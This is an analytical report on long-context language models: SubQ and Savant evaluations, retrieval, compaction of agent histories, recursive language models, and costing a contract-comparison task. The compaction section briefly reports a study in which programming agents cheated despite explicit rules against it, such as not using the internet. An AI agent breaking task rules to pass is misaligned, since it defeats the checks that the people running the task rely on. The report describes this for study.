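Appen's May evaluation covered the timings, RULER, MRCR and coding. In June, Appen ran the needle tests and tests of programming, business automation and science. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) write in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* that Subquadratic "engaged" Appen to do this. They don't state who paid, though a company that engages an evaluator usually pays for the work.

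They attribute the scores at 6 and 12 million tokens to a "nano variant" of the model. Ramirez and colleagues report the same scores for SubQ 1.1 Small, so the 12-million-token result may come from a smaller model than the one named in their paper's title.

Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh write that they carried out the May evaluation independently and had access only to the company's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. An API does not normally allow the kind of GPU profiling they report, so Subquadratic may have made special arrangements for the timings.

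Appen's involvement makes it much less likely that the scores are invented. It doesn't show that a model able to find a needle in 12 million tokens can also reason over them. Even after the June results, Depue told The Next Web that Subquadratic may have built something useful, but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the quadratic bottleneck. That was a fair assessment of the evidence outsiders could check.

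### Three MRCR scores

Subquadratic has published three MRCR scores for SubQ. Appen measured 86.2% on 100 texts. Dangel gave 83 as a research result and 65.9 as the production model's score, and said a third party had verified the latter. With 100 texts, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so 86.2 and 83 could come from the same model. The 65.9, the score that mattered to customers, almost certainly comes from a different version. Subquadratic compared its 86.2 with 78.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.0 for GPT-5.5, but the production model scored lower than both.

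The June report contains no MRCR score. Ramirez and colleagues explain that the versions with the best MRCR scores were often worse at practical tasks such as analysing contracts and code. This is believable, since some models also ranked very differently on ATLAS's synthetic and practical tests. But Ramirez's team scored its own practical tests and did not publish them. Without MRCR, the report's only long-context test beyond 128,000 tokens is the single-needle test.

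### SubQ Savant

Subquadratic released SubQ Savant on December 2, 2026, with a window of 4 million tokens. In June it had planned windows of up to 12 million by the end of the year. Dotson (2026), on the technology news site SiliconANGLE, reports that Alex Whedon, by then the chief executive, said he wanted customers to get used to 4 million first. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so filling the window costs 40 cents.

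All the scores so far come from the company itself. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, well above the 85.6% that Hsieh and colleagues required. This is the best evidence yet that SSA can do more than find a needle in a text of several million tokens. But the score is an average over 13 tasks, so it could still hide a serious weakness. Savant would get the same average if it scored 100% on the eight needle tasks and averaged 81% on the other five, or if it scored 100% on twelve tasks and 4% on the remaining one.

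The other two long-context scores are weak evidence of how Savant performs at 4 million tokens. Savant scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, which asks questions about sets of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. GPT-6 Luna, with a window of a million tokens, scored 84.2%. On LongBench v2, Savant scored 68%, where guessing would give 25%. Subquadratic gives the test's range of lengths as 8,000 to 2 million, but most of the texts are under 128,000 words, and a single average does not show how Savant did on the longest. On Fin-RATE, a test of financial analysis, Savant scored 52.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64.8%.

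Savant's speed fits the claim about cost. The median time to the first output token rises from 10.28 seconds at a million tokens to 45.00 seconds at 4 million, an increase of about 4.4 times. Linear growth would give 4 and purely quadratic growth 16. Splitting the time into a linear and a quadratic part, t = an + bn², with n in millions of tokens, gives

$$a+b=10.28,\qquad 4a+16b=45.00$$

so a ≈ 9.96 and b ≈ 0.32. The quadratic part would then be about 3% of the time at a million tokens and 11% at 4 million. Growth in proportion to n log n would fit the two figures equally well.

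Response times alone can't settle the question, because a provider can use more GPUs for longer prompts. With four times as many GPUs, dense attention would also take only about four times as long at 4 million tokens. Savant's low price and Appen's timings of the earlier version make extra GPUs an unlikely explanation.

No independent test of Savant seems to have appeared in its first days on sale. Epoch AI, a research institute, has measured how the time to the first token grows with prompt length for GPT-5.6 and Claude models, and it could do the same for Savant.

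### How much of the claim is supported

The claim that computation for attention grows about linearly with context length is well supported up to a million tokens and plausible up to 4 million. At 12 million, the evidence is that an earlier model, which may have been the nano variant, found one distinctive fact in 49 of 50 texts. On harder tasks, the longest outside test is MRCR at a million tokens, and the company's own longest is RULER at 4 million. Nobody has published evidence that SubQ can reason over 12 million tokens. A buyer should treat Savant as a model with a 4-million-token window and a promising but unconfirmed ability to use it.

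Four tests would settle most of the rest:

1. Subquadratic could run the original model with dense attention and the converted one with SSA on the same reasoning tasks, at lengths up to the original's 262,000 tokens. This would show what the conversion costs in ability.
2. Outsiders could run MRCR, GraphWalks and state-tracking tasks on Savant at 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, and publish each task's score separately. At the list price, 200 questions at 4 million tokens would cost $80 for input. The same tests at 12 million have to wait until Subquadratic gives outsiders access to a model with that window.
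3. A ledger test could look for a limit on how much each query reads. The tester would ask for totals over 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 relevant entries, and give the same ledgers to a dense-attention model. If Savant's errors rose much faster than the other model's, the selection would probably be leaving out entries that matter.
4. An evaluator with access to the hardware could time prefill on a fixed number of GPUs at 1, 4 and 12 million tokens. From the shortest to the longest, linear growth would multiply the time by 12 and quadratic growth by 144.

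## Handling material longer than the usable context

Some archives exceed Savant's context window of 4 million tokens, and a model's effective context length is often much shorter than its window. When material is too long for a model to use at once, a search program can pick out passages for it to read, the model can summarize what it has read and continue from the summary, or the model can search the text with code. Each method loses information in a different way.

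### Retrieval against long prompts

In retrieval, a developer cuts the material into chunks, and a search program ranks them against the question by shared words or similar meaning. The model reads only the top few. If the search misses a necessary chunk, the model cannot recover it, and the answer may still look complete. A search that finds each necessary chunk 95% of the time will find all five that an answer depends on only 77% of the time, assuming its misses are independent.

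*Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of legal documents, points out that putting the whole archive in the prompt avoids the risk of a search missing relevant text, but requires the model to process every clause for every question.

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compares long prompts with retrieval on 324 matched pairs of answers. An AI judge rated 73.1% of the long-prompt answers correct, against 65.4% of the retrieval answers. Only the long-prompt answer was rated correct in 52 pairs, and only the retrieval answer in 27. The paired formula for testing one's own documents gives a difference of 25/√79, or 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the judge sometimes marked a reply wrong for correctly saying that the documents did not settle the question.

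Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, came to the opposite conclusion with a different kind of retrieval. They put the documents in files and let the model search them repeatedly with command-line tools, reading a few thousand characters at a time. These are the scores when the model never held more than 16,000 tokens at once:

| Score (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, full text | Searching files | GPT-5.6 Sol, full text | Searching files |
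|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (several reports, cases or papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| RULER, 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

The RULER comparison is unfair to Opus 4.5, whose window is only 200,000 tokens. It also favors search, because RULER plants facts that are well suited to exact searches. On LOONG, the searching models wrote more than 20 times as many tokens as the models given the full text. On LongBench v2, the difference in output was small and accuracy hardly changed, so some of the gain on LOONG may come from working through the question at greater length.

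Still, a model that can search again after reading a passage seems to lose little by not having the whole text in its context, at least on these tests. At list prices, searching cut the cost of running LOONG with Opus 4.5 from $1,368 to $502, but raised the cost of running LongBench v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol from $79 to $90.

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, it helps to check whether the retrieved passages contained the evidence. If they didn't, the search needs work; otherwise, a better search won't help. This distinction is central to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026).

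### Summarizing earlier turns

An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, fills its context window with its own history. Most software for running agents handles this with compaction, in which the model writes a summary when the window is nearly full and the session continues from that summary alone. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model never again sees anything the summary omits.

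When an agent's history is compressed, the harm from losing information depends on whether the agent can find it elsewhere. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run, had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. The test is strict because the agent got no more steps than the original run had left.

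In web research, the success rate fell from 52.9% when the interruption came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A programming agent's progress is saved in the files, whereas a research agent's findings exist mostly in the conversation. Some summaries omitted findings, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of steps. Others presented tentative findings as settled, so the agent stopped too early.

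Belcak and colleagues found much smaller losses. Across six sets of agent tasks, compaction changed the two models' scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points. Their agents could reread files, which probably explains much of the difference. Compaction hurt weaker models more. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Qwen 3 Coder Next's score fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on one programming test.

A good score can also hide the loss of instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. The agents that cheated had begun before the first summary, so the lost rules don't explain why they started. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' instructions. They lost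 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from its files what it is building, but not which files it must leave unchanged.

It is therefore safer to keep standing rules outside the summary and reinsert them word for word. For other details, Belcak and colleagues suggest saving the full history in a searchable file. In their example, an agent records coin tosses. Its summary, like any fixed-size memory, eventually loses some of them. A file can hold them all, but the agent still has to detect when it needs to search it.

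### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed that a model should handle a long prompt as data for a program. A recursive language model (RLM) works like this:

1. The software stores the prompt as a variable in an interactive Python session. The model gets only a short description of it, including its length.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, search it or split it.
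3. That code can call a language model on any piece, including in a loop over thousands of pieces, and store the replies in further variables.
4. The model sees only a shortened version of what the code prints, then writes more code.
5. It repeats this until it returns a final answer, which can be a variable too long for the model to write out itself.

The compressed memories inside some models blur old tokens together, but here the original text stays intact.

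Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, on four main tasks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about program code. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions that depend on several of 1,000 documents, 22 to 40 times as much text as the window holds. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every line of a list and comparing the totals, and OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of users who meet a condition. The table gives scores and the average cost per question:

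| GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Direct reading | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (does not fit) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarizing | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Agent with keyword retrieval | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
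| RLM without calls to other models | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The RLM beat summarizing on every task, but the summaries came from GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model than the GPT-5-mini used for the RLM's calls. On the first two tasks, most of the benefit came from keeping the text outside the window and searching it with code. The ordinary coding agent OpenCode, given the text in a file, scored 64.0 and 94.0 on those tasks, slightly better than the RLM. It scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Calling a model on many pieces matters most when the answer depends on nearly every line. The RLM's 12-point gain over direct reading on OOLONG could be chance, with only 50 questions, but its gain on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large for that.

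In one run, another model, Qwen3-Coder, had 787 questions classified in batches of 100 and found 131 users who met the condition. It then used a few lines of code to list all 8,515 pairs of these users. But the model kept checking, repeated the classification several times, and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer.

Such runs make costs unpredictable. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct reading, but a few very long runs raised the average. The calls also ran one after another, which made the method slow.

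Later tests suggest that the method often makes results worse when the text would have fit in the context window. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the experiments with other models. With the method, Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek v3.2's rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it had scored zero because its answers were badly formatted. On a simple needle-in-a-haystack test, DeepSeek's score fell from 100% to 85%, and the time per question rose from 3.6 to 89 seconds. Wang used only 20 questions per test, and the OOLONG texts had at most 65,536 tokens.

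*SEER* (2026) reports a similar loss on seven sets of document questions. A version of Qwen3-8B that Zhang and colleagues had trained as an RLM scored 42.6, while the ordinary model reading directly scored 52.3. *LCM* (2026), which proposes a rival system, calls the extra delay and cost on such texts a "short-context penalty".

The RLM's performance also depends on the type of question. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), the RLM did better than a team of cooperating agents on OOLONG but worse on LongBench v2, and a combination of the two did best on both. In the tests for *π²* (2026), more than half of the RLM results were incomplete because the released software overflowed the context window.

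### What deployed systems do

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. For conversations that regularly approach the limit, it recommends compaction on Anthropic's servers. The API can also delete old tool results. Without such measures, the API keeps every earlier turn in full, whereas a chat app may drop the oldest turns first.

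A chat app can therefore lose text that the model behind it could still use. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reported complaints about Google's app, for which Google advertises up to a million tokens on paid plans. One user estimated that the app retained only about 16,000 tokens of a conversation, or 25 to 30 messages. In *1M Token Context?*, a post on Google's developer forum, another user put the limit at 150,000 to 200,000 tokens.

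These estimates differ about tenfold, and neither user could see what the app sent to the model. Some users said that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, provided the full window. That suggests the app was leaving text out, but a model can also miss early details in a conversation it receives in full. To check which is happening, a user can ask the app about a distinctive detail from early in the conversation, then paste the whole conversation into AI Studio and ask again. If only the second attempt works, the app is probably leaving text out.

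### A worked case: 3 million tokens of contracts

Suppose a company has 300 contracts of 10,000 tokens each and a model with a million-token context window. The company's tests show that the model compares clauses reliably only in prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Input costs $8 per million tokens, as with Claude Fable 5.2.

A lawyer first wants to know which supplier may end its contract if the company is taken over. Retrieval suits this question, and forty chunks of 500 tokens add up to 20,000 tokens, which costs 16 cents. The clause may use the phrase "acquiring a majority of the shares" without mentioning a takeover, so the search should try several wordings. Once the search finds a likely clause, the model should read that whole contract for exceptions.

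The lawyer can quickly verify a clause that the search finds. A reply that no such clause exists is much less reliable, because the search may have missed one. If a lot depends on the answer, the model should read all 300 contracts, one at a time, which would cost $24.

Next, the lawyer wants to know whether any contracts conflict. Two of them might give different distributors exclusive rights to the same region. Neither clause looks wrong by itself, so there is no obvious phrase to search for, and 300 contracts make 44,850 pairs. Simply splitting the archive into prompts that fit leaves most pairs uncompared:

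| Arrangement | Prompts | Tokens read | Input cost | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate prompts of 750,000 tokens | 4 | 3 million | $24 | 25% |
| Seven groups, every two together (about 860,000 tokens) | 21 | 18 million | $144 | 100% |
| Thirty groups, every two together (200,000 tokens) | 435 | 87 million | $696 | 100% |
| Every two contracts together (20,000 tokens) | 44,850 | 897 million | $7,176 | 100% |

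If T is the size of the archive and W the size of a prompt, each group fills half a prompt, so there are 2T/W groups. The model has to read each group together with every other one, which makes a total of

$$T\left(\frac{2T}{W}-1\right)$$

tokens. Halving the usable length therefore roughly doubles the cost. The second arrangement fits the window, but its prompts are four times as long as this model can handle reliably. The third is the cheapest that stays within the tested length.

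A cheaper method resembles an RLM. The model reads each contract once and fills in a table of the terms that could conflict, such as exclusivity, region, dates and payment, with the clause number for each. At 500 tokens per contract, the table is 150,000 tokens long, which is short enough for the model to read reliably in one prompt. A program sorts the table by region and subject, and the model then reads in full each pair of contracts that appears to conflict. With 200 pairs, the total is about $63, including $6 for writing the table.

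*ContraVis* (2026) warns that fixed-size chunks can separate clauses that depend on each other, so whole contracts are a better input here. The method's weakness is that the table, like any summary, leaves out details. If it has no column for insurance, the model will miss a conflict between two contracts' insurance terms.

Published scores don't help much in judging this risk, because the contract tests listed in *Inject or Navigate?* use single documents. The company can measure the risk by planting 50 conflicts of various kinds in copies of its contracts. If the method finds 45, it catches about 90% of such conflicts, give or take about 8 points, and the five it missed may show which columns to add.
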